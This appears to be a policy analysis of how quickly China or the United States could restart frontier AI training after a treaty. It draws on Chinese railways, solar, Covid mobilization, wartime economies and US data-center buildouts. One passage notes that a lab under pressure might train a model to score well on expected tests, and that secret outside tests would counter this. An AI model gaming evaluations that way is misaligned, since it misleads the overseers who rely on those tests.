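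The economists Yatang Lin, Yu Qin and Zhuan Xie, writing for the London School of Economics, compared patent records before and after the contracts. Applications rose by 42 percent in the cities and fields that received the technology, and by 20 percent when the train makers and their suppliers were excluded. Patents are a rough measure of skill, but these increases are good evidence that the knowledge spread.

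A country that had just left an AI treaty could not count on this kind of help, since foreign companies would probably be under orders not to sell to it.

### The Wenzhou crash and the debt

On July 23, 2011, lightning disabled a high-speed train near Wenzhou, and faulty signals let another train run into it. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. Railway Gazette reported that investigators blamed serious design flaws in the signaling equipment and sloppy management. The government held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, who had driven the expansion as railway minister and had already lost that job over corruption.

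*Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) reports that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. The government lowered train speeds and reviewed its construction plans. Banks had also become wary of the ministry's debts, and by October work had stopped on about 10,000 kilometers of track. The state then ordered the banks to resume lending. The network grew by 2,755 kilometers in 2012, more than in the year before the crash.

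Many of the lines lose money. To cover upkeep and interest, a line needs:

passengers a year = (upkeep + interest per km) ÷ (fare − running cost per passenger-km)

Lawrence and colleagues put the annual cost of a 350 km/h line at 2.3 million yuan per kilometer for upkeep and 3.25 million for interest. At a margin of 0.27 yuan per passenger-kilometer, the line needs about 21 million passengers a year to cover both. Slower lines have lower fares and would need more than 50 million. In 2016, nine of the fifteen fast lines studied could pay their interest, and none of the sixteen slower ones could.

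The national railway company owed 6.2 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, according to a Ming Pao report summarized by Chinascope. Its profit in the first half of 2026 was a record, but only 1.85 billion yuan on revenue of 589 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China State Railway Grows First-Half Earnings on Robust Demand, Lower Debt Ratio*. The company's accounts leave out benefits such as passengers' saved time. Counting these, Lawrence and colleagues estimate that the 2015 network returned 8 percent a year. Lines built since then mostly serve smaller places, so their return may be lower.

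The same lending policy would be much more wasteful if it paid for AI clusters that nobody used. AI chips lose most of their value in a few years, whereas a railway can still be useful if it takes twenty years to attract passengers.

### Solar panels

China's solar industry began with exports. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and Chinese entrepreneurs set up factories to supply the German market. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in Wuxi in 2001 with about $6 million from investors linked to the city government. Other city governments, wanting solar companies of their own, offered cheap land, tax breaks and help with bank loans. In the late 2000s China exported more than 90 percent of the panels it made.

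Foreign demand then weakened, and the United States and Europe restricted imports from China. Beijing responded by creating a market at home, guaranteeing a price for solar power nationwide from 2011.

| Year | Panels made (GW) | Installed in China (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | Under 1 |
| 2015 | 46 | 15 |
| 2020 | 125 | 48 |
| 2022 | 289 | 87 |
| 2023 | 499 | 217 |
| 2024 | 588 | 278 |
| 2025 | 310 in the first half | 315 |
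| 2026 | – | 180–240 (industry forecast, February) |

Private companies made most of China's solar panels and competed mainly on price. They copied each other's improvements within months and built larger factories to lower their costs, often before they had customers for the extra output. State companies bought many of the panels for large solar farms, and private installers put others on rooftops.

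Solar installations closely tracked government price support. In May 2018 Beijing suddenly cut its subsidies, and installations fell from 53 gigawatts in 2017 to 30 in 2019. In 2025 it decided that projects finished after May would lose their guaranteed price. Developers connected 93 gigawatts that month, though no ministry had ordered them to build that much, and 14 in June.

Some solar manufacturers suffered heavy losses. Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in 2013, and its main subsidiary went bankrupt. By 2024 Chinese factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while the world installed about 600. Panel prices in China fell by about two thirds in two years. LONGi and Tongwei, two of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion and 7 billion yuan in 2024. Reuters calculated that five leading companies had cut nearly a third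 of their workers that year.

Beijing has found it harder to shrink the solar industry than to expand it. In 2025 it began a campaign against ruinous price-cutting. That December, makers of polysilicon, the raw material for panels, formed a joint company to buy up and close surplus plants, but a month later the market regulator warned them not to fix prices or output. Local governments also resist closing factories that employ their residents and pay them taxes.

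Competition among subsidized companies therefore explains more of solar's growth than state command does. The state supplied cheap credit and a market, but it did not know which companies would win. That growth took about two decades, so it is a poor guide to a restart that has to produce one AI model within months.

### Hospitals and masks in 2020

On January 23, 2020, the day Wuhan went into lockdown, the city ordered a 1,000-bed emergency hospital called Huoshenshan. The first patients arrived on February 4. A second hospital, Leishenshan, with about 1,600 beds, opened four days later.

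The designers worked from drawings of Xiaotangshan, a hospital that Beijing had built in a week during the SARS outbreak of 2003. A state construction company based in Wuhan sent thousands of workers, who set prefabricated rooms on a concrete base. State Grid connected the power by January 31, using 24 transformers with a combined capacity of about 15 megawatts. The example cluster of 500,000 H100s would need nearly fifty times as much capacity, and it would need large transformers, which are rarely in stock.

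Wuhan also turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 wards for people with mild cases. The first opened within days of the decision, and together they treated about 12,000 patients. These wards are a better comparison for a quick AI restart than the new hospitals, because a government could similarly convert data centers that already run AI models for customers.

Mask production grew just as fast.

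| Date in 2020 | Masks made in China a day |
|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | About 20 million (capacity) |
| February 1 | About 10 million |
| February 29 | 116 million |

The first 10 million of the increase needed little more than workers returning from the Lunar New Year holiday. The rest needed new machines, but these were fairly simple, and China already made them. The carmaker BYD designed its own machines and produced its first masks on February 17, nine days after announcing the plan. By mid-March it was making 5 million a day. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, also made masks, and the state oil company Sinopec built plants for the filter fabric, which had become the main shortage.

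Beijing removed much of the financial risk for manufacturers. It promised to buy suitable surplus supplies, and the central bank provided 300 billion yuan for cheap loans to companies on an official list. High prices attracted other manufacturers without any government order. Local officials also requisitioned masks, sometimes from each other. In February the city of Dali seized a shipment bound for Chongqing, then had to apologize and return what it could.

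Quality suffered in the rush. In March the Netherlands recalled 600,000 Chinese masks that did not filter properly, and Spain returned test kits that missed most infections. China then tightened its export checks, and by late April inspectors had seized more than 89 million substandard masks at home. A buyer could test a mask in minutes, so these failures were discovered quickly.

### Vaccines and the end of zero-Covid

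China's vaccine program shows that the country had much more difficulty using the same system to work with an unfamiliar technology. Sinopharm's vaccine used killed virus, a method manufacturers had known for decades. Chinese regulators approved it for general use on December 31, 2020, twenty days after the United States authorized Pfizer's. Chinese companies went on to make billions of doses of killed-virus vaccines.

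The first Chinese mRNA vaccine did not win emergency approval until March 2023, more than two years after Pfizer's, even though several companies had been working on one with plenty of money and official support. Technical difficulty was probably only part of the reason for the delay. The Chinese company Fosun had held the local rights to BioNTech's vaccine since March 2020, but regulators never approved it for the general public on the mainland and did not say why. Many observers suspected that Beijing wanted a Chinese product to come first.

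Under the zero-Covid policy, officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak, and they put enormous effort into testing and quarantine. They were less thorough about vaccinating the old, and only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster by November 2022. When Beijing dropped most of its restrictions on December 7, after protests, hospitals were overwhelmed and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, while outside researchers estimated well over a million deaths in all.

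Local leaders had concentrated on case counts, which could end their careers and were easier to check every day than readiness for reopening. A government that judged an AI restart by how many chips were running could make a similar mistake.

### A chip factory without chips

Wuhan Hongxin, the failed chipmaker, had most of the advantages of the successful campaigns. Beijing had made semiconductors a priority, and Wuhan was eager to host a major plant. The company, founded in November 2017, promised to make 14-nanometer and then 7-nanometer chips, which only a few manufacturers could make.

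A private Beijing company with no record in the industry held 90 percent of the shares but never paid in the capital it had promised. A Wuhan district held the rest. The project still showed convincing signs of progress. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that December it held a ceremony for the arrival of an advanced Dutch lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon.

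A month later Hongxin mortgaged the machine to a local bank for about 580 million yuan. Contractors were already suing over unpaid bills. In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project was short of money and could stop at any time. It took over the company that November and dismissed the remaining staff in early 2021.

District officials could see the land, the buildings and the machine, but they probably could not judge whether the company could make the chips. The state had money and patience for the industry as a whole. SMIC, a chipmaker with nearly two decades of experience, began producing 14-nanometer chips in 2019. The difference between the two companies was largely whether the people in charge had done the work before.

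### Which conditions would a restart meet?

| Condition | Data centers | Power lines | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven technology | Yes | Yes | Up to the last permitted size |
| Repeated units | Racks and halls | Towers and substations | One main run |
| Cheap credit | Useful, but chips age quickly | Useful | Little help once chips are in place |
| Visible results | The building, but not its usefulness | Yes | Partly |
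| Existing capacity | Plenty of builders, few good chips | Yes | A small number of experienced people |

Power lines are the closest comparison. State Grid started work on a roughly 3,300-kilometer line from Xinjiang to Anhui in January 2016 and switched it on at the end of 2018, while American lines take ten years on average. But three years would still be too long for a quick restart, so China would gain most from lines it already had.

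Data centers fit almost as well. But as with the railways, officials can build more than customers need, and some centers have already sat partly idle.

A frontier model meets the fewest of these conditions. The state could use money and orders to gather the chips, but engineers would still have to choose a design, prepare the data and work out why a training run was failing. DeepSeek's failures with Huawei chips suggest how hard that last task can be.

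Progress is also hard to judge from outside. During a training run, engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting its training data. A falling loss is a good sign, but officials cannot use it to predict exactly what the finished model will be able to do. They could test the model afterwards, though a laboratory under pressure might train it to do well on the expected tests. Secret tests set by outside experts would reduce this risk.

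If Chinese leaders wanted results as quickly as in 2020, they would do best to repeat the last permitted training run with more chips and data and as few other changes as possible. That would probably produce a better model, but it might not match the model of a rival willing to try something new.

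## Do authoritarian states mobilize new technology faster than democracies?

Authoritarian states do not generally mobilize new technology faster than democracies, though a few have done it very fast in emergencies. In 1942 the Soviet Union shifted a third of its economy into war, more than any other great power shifted in a single year. Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy shifted less in their first full year of fighting than Britain or the United States did. China's political system could help or hurt an AI restart in particular ways, but we cannot predict much from the fact that it is authoritarian alone.

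This question is hard to answer partly because "mobilizing technology" can mean four different things, and a country may be good at some and bad at others.

| Ability | What it means | The Soviet record |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Making something first | Launched the first satellite in 1957 |
| Adopting | Taking up a new technology early | Tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed |
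| Spreading | Getting it into wide use across the economy | Fell far behind the West in everyday computing |
| Concentrating | Moving resources quickly into one purpose | Devoted 61 percent of output to the military in 1942 |

People often use evidence about one of these abilities to argue about another. China's solar boom mostly spread a known technology, but people cite it as a sign that China will invent the best AI. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States, yet people cite its weak computing as a sign that dictatorships cannot run crash programs. An AI restart would mainly require concentrating resources, plus some invention if the new model had to go well beyond the old ones.

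### The argument for authoritarian speed

Fewer people can block a decision in an authoritarian state. An American developer may need a county board, a state regulator and a judge to agree, while Chinese leaders can overrule most local objections. But those leaders can also reverse their own policies with little to stop them. In July 2021 Beijing abruptly banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. Companies that remember such reversals have a reason to avoid investments they cannot recover.

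Leaders who face no elections can also support a project for decades. The officials who carry it out plan less far ahead, because they want their next promotion and are afraid to report failure. In 1958, Chinese officials exaggerated the harvest so much that Beijing announced 375 million tonnes of grain, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on such reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

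A government that controls capital can pay for a project without persuading investors that it will make money, but the money tends to go to favored firms. China's state-owned industrial companies have long borrowed more easily than private ones while earning lower returns. In a restart, the best-connected laboratory might get chips before the most capable one.

Finally, an authoritarian government can silence opponents. China has no equivalent of the American ballot measures against data centers. But this also silences people with useful warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told colleagues about a new SARS-like illness. An engineer who thought a training run was going wrong might hesitate to say so if the country's leaders had publicly committed to the run.

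These objections do not show that authoritarian states are slower on balance. Quick decisions may matter more than frank reports for tasks that officials can easily inspect, such as connecting a substation, while training a model depends more on frank reports.

### Inventing

Economists have long expected autocracies to discourage invention, because rulers can seize an inventor's profits and may fear the changes new technology brings. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found an exception in Chinese facial recognition.

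ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* describes a study that combined records of local unrest, police purchases and new software, covering 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more AI purchases, so the researchers also used changes in the weather, and the results were similar. Weather affects whether people protest but presumably not what the police would otherwise buy. In places that already had more of the technology, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

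The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract from a police agency in an area with unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, including some for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, and firms without contracts showed no sign of suffering.

The researchers describe most of the new products as small advances and do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation. They did not compare China with a democracy, and they note that American military research produced the internet in a similar way. Their evidence shows that an authoritarian state can be a good customer for a technology its rulers want. Chinese leaders would want a frontier model too, but these gains came from two years of steady purchases rather than an emergency order.

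### Adopting

The internet is the best-studied case of adoption. In *The Digital Divide*, Milner (2005) followed 184 countries from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, 12 percent of people in the average democracy had internet access, compared with 2 percent in the average autocracy, though much of that gap reflected wealth.

| Countries, by income | Online in democracies, 2000 | Online in autocracies, 2000 |
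|---|---|---|
| Rich | Nearly 30% | 17% |
| Middle-income | 6% | 2% |
| Poor | 0.5% | 0.3% |

To separate democracy's effect from other influences, Milner compared each country with itself over time, controlling for income, urbanization, telephone lines and other factors. A one-point rise in democracy was associated with about 3 percent more users. The result held for three measures of democracy. An earlier study had found that democracy's effect disappeared after controlling for social and economic conditions, but it covered only one year.

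Milner's explanation is that autocrats had reason to slow the internet's spread because it let citizens share uncensored news and organize. Governments could do this with filters, high prices or police monitoring. Autocrats also could not convincingly promise investors not to impose such controls later.

Democracies' early lead in internet adoption did not last. Stier argues in *Internet diffusion and regime type* that democracies adopt first, but autocracies adopt at comparable rates once the economic benefits outweigh the political risks. By that logic, Chinese leaders might restrict a chatbot that criticized them while hurrying to train a model for the army or industry.

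For military technology, regime type seems to matter less than cost and organization. In Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, adoption depends on how much money an innovation takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarizes the main cases. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganization, so rich states could adopt them fairly easily. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization.

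Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was so attached to battleships that it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The United States, a democracy, and Japan, which was increasingly run by its military, both saw that carriers could strike on their own. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, finds that nearly every kind of regime has an incentive to adopt AI for military use, because democracies want to risk fewer soldiers and autocrats want to rely less on soldiers they do not trust.

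The theory's weak point is that organizational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used age as a proxy in studying terrorist groups, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be better. Still, the theory sensibly predicts that in a restart, a company that had recently trained large models would need a lot of money but little reorganization, while an army or ministry taking over the work for the first time would need a lot of both, in either country.

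### Spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that people overrate invention and that diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy, matters more for national power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) finds that past industrial revolutions favored countries that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. For example, Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from machine tools because it had more mechanics and engineers who could use them.

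Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that China looks much weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at innovating. Ding found that China ranked about 14th on average for innovation capacity and about 47th for diffusion capacity on indicators from a global innovation index for 2020. He calls this gap a diffusion deficit and compares it with that of the postwar Soviet Union, which produced impressive science that its factories were slow to use.

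In the discussion *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner calls Ding's theory "an apolitical theory". The objection matters because a government might deliberately fix a weakness it has noticed. In August 2025, Beijing announced an "AI Plus" campaign, which targets 70 percent adoption of certain AI devices and software agents by 2027. *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, a Sinica podcast interview with Ding, discusses whether strong technology companies and freely available models are already closing the gap.

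Estimates of AI use in China differ too widely for a ranking of countries by AI use to show much about which regimes mobilize technology faster. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) put the United Arab Emirates first, with 64 percent of working-age people using AI, followed by Singapore with 61. The Emirates are a monarchy, and one party has governed Singapore since before independence. The United States came 24th with 28 percent, and China was near the world average of 16. A Chinese government body, however, counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. The Chinese count relies on surveys. Microsoft starts from use of its own products and adjusts for countries where they are less common, a method that may well miss many people who use only Chinese apps.

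Diffusion also works too slowly to determine the outcome of a restart. Ding describes changes that took decades, whereas a country that already had the chips could train a model in months, even if none of its factories had adopted AI. Past diffusion would matter mainly by increasing the supply of engineers. A country where thousands of firms had adapted AI models for their own use would have more people able to run a cluster, even if few of them had worked on a frontier model.

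### Fighting wars

Research on wars comes closer to emergency mobilization, but most of it is about who won, not who mobilized first. Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, argued that democracies fight well because voters limit how much rulers can take for themselves, which leaves the economy richer and the public more willing to support a war. In Lake's sample of wars since 1816, democracies won about four times out of five, and other states less than half the time.

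Stam and Reiter's *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* examined interstate wars from 1816 to 1982 and found that democracies were more likely to win both the wars they started and those in which they were attacked. One explanation is that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they are likely to lose office if they lose.

Desch's *Democracy and Victory* reviewed major wars since 1815 and concluded that "regime type hardly matters." It found that military power, nationalism and how much each side cared about the outcome mattered more. Alexander Downes's *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies* (2009) objected that earlier work showing a democratic advantage left out draws and grouped countries that joined a war late with countries that were attacked. When Downes changed both, democracies no longer had a clear advantage. Reiter's *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy,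 Selection Effects, and Victory* answers critics, so the dispute is still open.

The selection argument also applies to a treaty exit. A government that chooses when to leave can prepare its sites and contracts beforehand, while its rival has to react. If that government then restarted first, observers might credit its political system for a lead that came from preparing early.

Mobilization may also do more political harm to elected leaders than to dictators. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* argues that military spending often displaces social spending, which matters more to leaders who answer to the general public. An American restart would largely avoid this problem if companies paid for it.

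### Who mobilized fastest in the Second World War?

The economic historian Mark Harrison measured mobilization directly. The table uses his figures from *World War II* (2019) to compare military spending in each country's first full year of fighting with the year before.

| Country | Years | Military share of output | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1941–42 | 28% to 61% | 33 |
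| Britain | 1939–40 | 15% to 44% | 29 |
| United States | 1941–42 | 11% to 31% | 20 |
| Germany | 1939–40 | 23% to 40% | 17 |
| Italy | 1940–41 | 12% to 23% | 11 |
| Japan | 1941–42 | 27% to 33% | 6 |

Among the countries compared, the Soviet Union mobilized fastest, and the other three dictatorships and military-led states, Germany, Japan and Italy, mobilized slowest. Germany and Japan had less room to rise because they had already armed heavily, and Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. But the Soviet Union also started high, and Italy mobilized slowly despite starting low.

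*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) attributes most of the pattern in wartime mobilization to wealth. Across fourteen cases from the two world wars, and allowing for distance from the fighting, a country with twice the income per person shifted about 19 more percentage points of its output to the war in the first year. Poor countries struggled mainly because of food. When factories switched to weapons, peasants could no longer buy much with their earnings, so they kept their grain and the cities went hungry.

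The Soviet Union was the main exception, shifting about 32 points more than its income and location would predict. Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, which let the state feed soldiers and war workers first and leave the peasants with what remained. The economy still nearly collapsed in 1942. Harrison concludes that a country preparing for a twentieth-century war did best with either a wealthy free-market economy or totalitarian control combined with indifference to its people's suffering, and that "nothing in between made much difference."

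China today is much poorer per person than the United States, but this would hardly slow a restart. The limit that Harrison describes applies when a war takes a third or half of everything a country produces. A data center like OpenAI's $40 billion campus in Texas would cost about 0.2 percent of China's annual output, and Beijing could find that much without Stalin's methods. Wealth would matter more in a long contest in which each country kept building larger sites.

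### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for several years, makes the best-known recent version of the argument about speed in *Breakneck* (2025). He calls China an "engineering state" that tries to solve most problems by building, and the United States a "lawyerly society" that is better at blocking things, good and bad. All nine members of China's top party committee in 2002 had trained as engineers. Every Democratic nominee for president or vice president from 1984 to 2020 had attended law school.

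Wang also criticizes China in the book, describing the one-child policy and zero-Covid as attempts to engineer people that had terrible results. Wang argues that China needs to protect individuals more and that the United States needs to build more.

One objection is that lawyers also governed the United States during its great building periods. They held about 60 percent of the seats in Congress in the 1960s and less than 40 percent by 2015, according to Nick Robinson's *The Decline of the Lawyer-Politician* (2017), yet building slowed over those decades. Wang answers that lawyers who had once made deals for builders turned to regulating and suing them. On this account, much of the explanation lies in the laws that were passed, including the environmental laws of the 1970s, rather than in who governs.

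Party control over land, banks and careers probably explains more about Chinese construction than the leaders' engineering degrees do. By 2017 most members of the Politburo Standing Committee had trained in subjects other than engineering, and China kept building. The Soviet Union also had many engineers in its leadership, including Leonid Brezhnev, but its economy stagnated.

Wang's contrast is most useful for new construction, so it fits the fights over new American data centers better than it fits a restart in an existing one. American companies also build software and train models very quickly, and "lawyerly" seems a poor description of their engineering teams.

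### Why the comparisons are weak

There are very few cases to compare. Harrison's estimate for command economies rests on one country in one war. If the Soviet Union had mobilized fast only because Germany had invaded it, the invasion's effect would still appear in the estimate as an effect of the command system. Even the effect of wealth is hard to isolate. In Harrison's figures on wartime economic growth, it is no longer statistically significant after controlling for distance from the front, because the richest countries tended to be the farthest away.

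Regime type is also correlated with income and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes, keep records and carry out its decisions. Rich democracies usually have more state capacity than poor autocracies, so we can infer little from a simple average about China, which has a very capable government. Milner compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, but a country that becomes democratic may open its economy at the same time, and either change could increase the number of internet users.

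Democracies also use state direction. Japan organized its leading computer companies in the Fifth Generation project of 1982–1992, which aimed to leap ahead in AI and had little commercial effect. The United States put people on the moon with a government program. Because democracies direct technology too, evidence about how well governments do this should not count as evidence about dictatorship.

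Comparisons are also biased because people remember successes more than failures. Suppose an authoritarian state starts 20 technology campaigns and 5 succeed, while a democracy starts 5 and 3 succeed. Counting only successes puts the authoritarian state ahead by 5 to 3, although its success rate is 25 percent and the democracy's is 60 percent. Censorship worsens this bias by hiding failures, as in official Chinese accounts that leave out the failed chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin.

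### Months instead of decades

Most of these studies average over dozens of countries or many years, so they are weak evidence about two unusual countries over a few months. China and the United States both have huge economies, capable governments and companies that have trained frontier models. They differ little in the factors that drive the averages, such as whether a state can collect taxes or whether its people own telephones.

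Two findings carry over reasonably well. Organizations do best with work close to what they already do, which favors leaving training to experienced teams in both countries. Authoritarian results also vary widely with the rulers' priorities, as the wartime figures suggest, though those figures cover only six countries. An outside analyst should therefore be less certain about China's restart time than about America's, without assuming it would be shorter.

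The size of the possible advantage is easier to estimate. Suppose both countries had a cluster ready for the 58-day run, and China needed 10 days to decide and issue orders while the United States needed 40. China would finish 30 days earlier. If Chinese engineers knew about a serious flaw in the data but kept quiet until the run was half finished, starting again would add 29 days and leave China one day ahead.

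## Would companies or Washington lead an American restart?

Companies would probably lead an American restart if they still had their data centers, while Washington would lift its prohibitions and take on some of the risk. They own the hardware, employ the people and spend far more on computing than any federal program does. Their advantage would shrink the longer the treaty lasted, because a company has little reason to pay for capacity it may never be allowed to use.

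### Who owns and pays for the hardware

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which draws on company filings, puts their combined capital spending in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars. Forecasts for 2026 from the four largest spenders alone total $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

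| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026 |
| Alibaba | About $53 billion | Three years from 2025 |
| ByteDance | About $23 billion | 2026, as planned in late 2025 |
| Federal civilian AI research | Roughly $3 billion | A year, in recent budgets |
| DPA Fund | Up to $750 million | Carried over between years |

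Some of the corporate spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Even so, the four companies together spent about $2.3 billion a day that quarter. At that rate, the DPA Fund's carryover would last eight hours, and the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for 2027 would last about thirteen days.

China's large sites are also much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about a twentieth of the largest American site. But estimates for China are uncertain. In November 2026 Epoch raised its figure for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, to 97,000, then cut it to 53,000 five days later.

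The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A restart would therefore often need a contract between a chip owner and a developer, but these contracts can take effect quickly. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its rival xAI with computing power equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The companies made the deal without a government order, and Anthropic was due to get access that same month.

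### How xAI built Colossus

The two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee, are the best evidence of how fast a private company can build. xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, started work in an empty former Electrolux appliance factory on April 24, 2024. By September 2, 131 days later, it had 100,000 H100s running on 139 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives 122 days and describes the cluster as built from scratch, although the factory was already standing.

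Finke bases the recommended notice period on a four-month build that matches this one. Four months is a record for 100,000 chips, a fifth of the cluster in the example run, and the building was ready-made, so it is weak evidence of how long a new gigawatt site would take.

Utilities told xAI that powering its first cluster would take years, according to the energy-data firm Cleanview, so the company brought in mobile gas generators. It did the same on a larger scale at Colossus 2. Land clearing there began on February 28, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors were running by October 19. By June 15, 2026, the site had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. It has since grown to 1,246 megawatts and is the largest known AI data center,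 according to Epoch AI.

Even xAI fell behind the most optimistic forecasts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported an analysts' estimate that the site could go from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt in three months, but it took about eight.

Two other large sites were even slower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) covers the Texas site, where Oracle owns the chips, and its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) covers Amazon's site in Indiana. The times below are measured from the first land clearing.

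| Site | Work began | First phase running | More than 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 13 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 24 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |

These dates could be off by a month or more. Epoch AI estimates them mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements, and when it lacks better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. But such errors are too small to explain the gap between xAI and the others.

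Part of the gap comes from legal shortcuts. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July 2026 the state counted 69 turbines there, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts.

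The NAACP sued in April, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). A Pentagon official swore that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, as The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026) reports. Liability is still undecided.

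Other companies could copy some of this after a treaty, but probably not all at once. They would be competing for a limited number of mobile turbines, empty factories near good power lines, and states willing to overlook a missing permit.

### Why companies would start first

If the treaty had left large inference sites running, a company would need little from Washington except permission. At least five American sites now exceed the example cluster's 500,000 H100s. Colossus 2, at its November size, could complete the example run of 10^27 operations in about 20 days at 40 percent utilization if fast links connected all its buildings.

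The company would also have a strong reason to hurry. Gaffney cites an estimate from Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so opening a gigawatt site one year earlier would bring in $10–12 billion. A company with the best model could also expect more customers, and each company would know its rivals were thinking the same way.

Several companies starting separately would also give the country some protection if one chose a bad design, because another might not. But they would bid against each other for engineers and turbines, and each would be tempted to shorten its safety tests.

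During the cap, companies' interests would differ. A leader would lose its technical edge as rivals reached the same limit, and would have to compete more on price. Companies that mostly rent out chips could do well for years. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to expire on a fixed date could prepare in the months before it, and that the date would also give them an occasion to lobby against renewal. A treaty with an end date would therefore keep American companies readier to restart than one that lasted until somebody withdrew.

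### After years under a treaty

The largest companies might come out of a long treaty with plenty of cash. They now spend nearly everything they earn. Operating cash flow at the five big owners has grown about 23 percent a year and their capital spending about 70 percent, so Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. A treaty that stopped most new construction would free up hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

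But shareholders would want much of that money back and might not want to risk it on AI again. The independent laboratories would be in a weaker position than the cloud companies because they depend more on investors who are paying for future models. Some might not survive a cap of five or ten years, and a company-led restart would then begin with whoever had bought their weights and hired their staff.

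A treaty would also leave companies paying for things they could not fully use, or negotiating their way out of contracts. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to Fitzgerald. Suppliers who had lost orders would presumably ask for larger deposits the next time, and a company whose chip orders had lapsed would have to wait behind other customers to reorder.

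Google's accounting suggests what would last. Google spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years and the cost of data centers over seven to forty. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to the equipment with the six-year life.

If companies gave up their power supply, other buyers would take it. When OpenAI and Oracle dropped six planned buildings in Abilene, Microsoft leased the sites along with 700 megawatts of capacity, according to the data-center specialist Lockwood. That is about as much power as the example cluster needs, including cooling. Under a treaty, the next tenant might be a factory with a twenty-year contract, and a company that wanted the power back would have to buy out that contract or look elsewhere.

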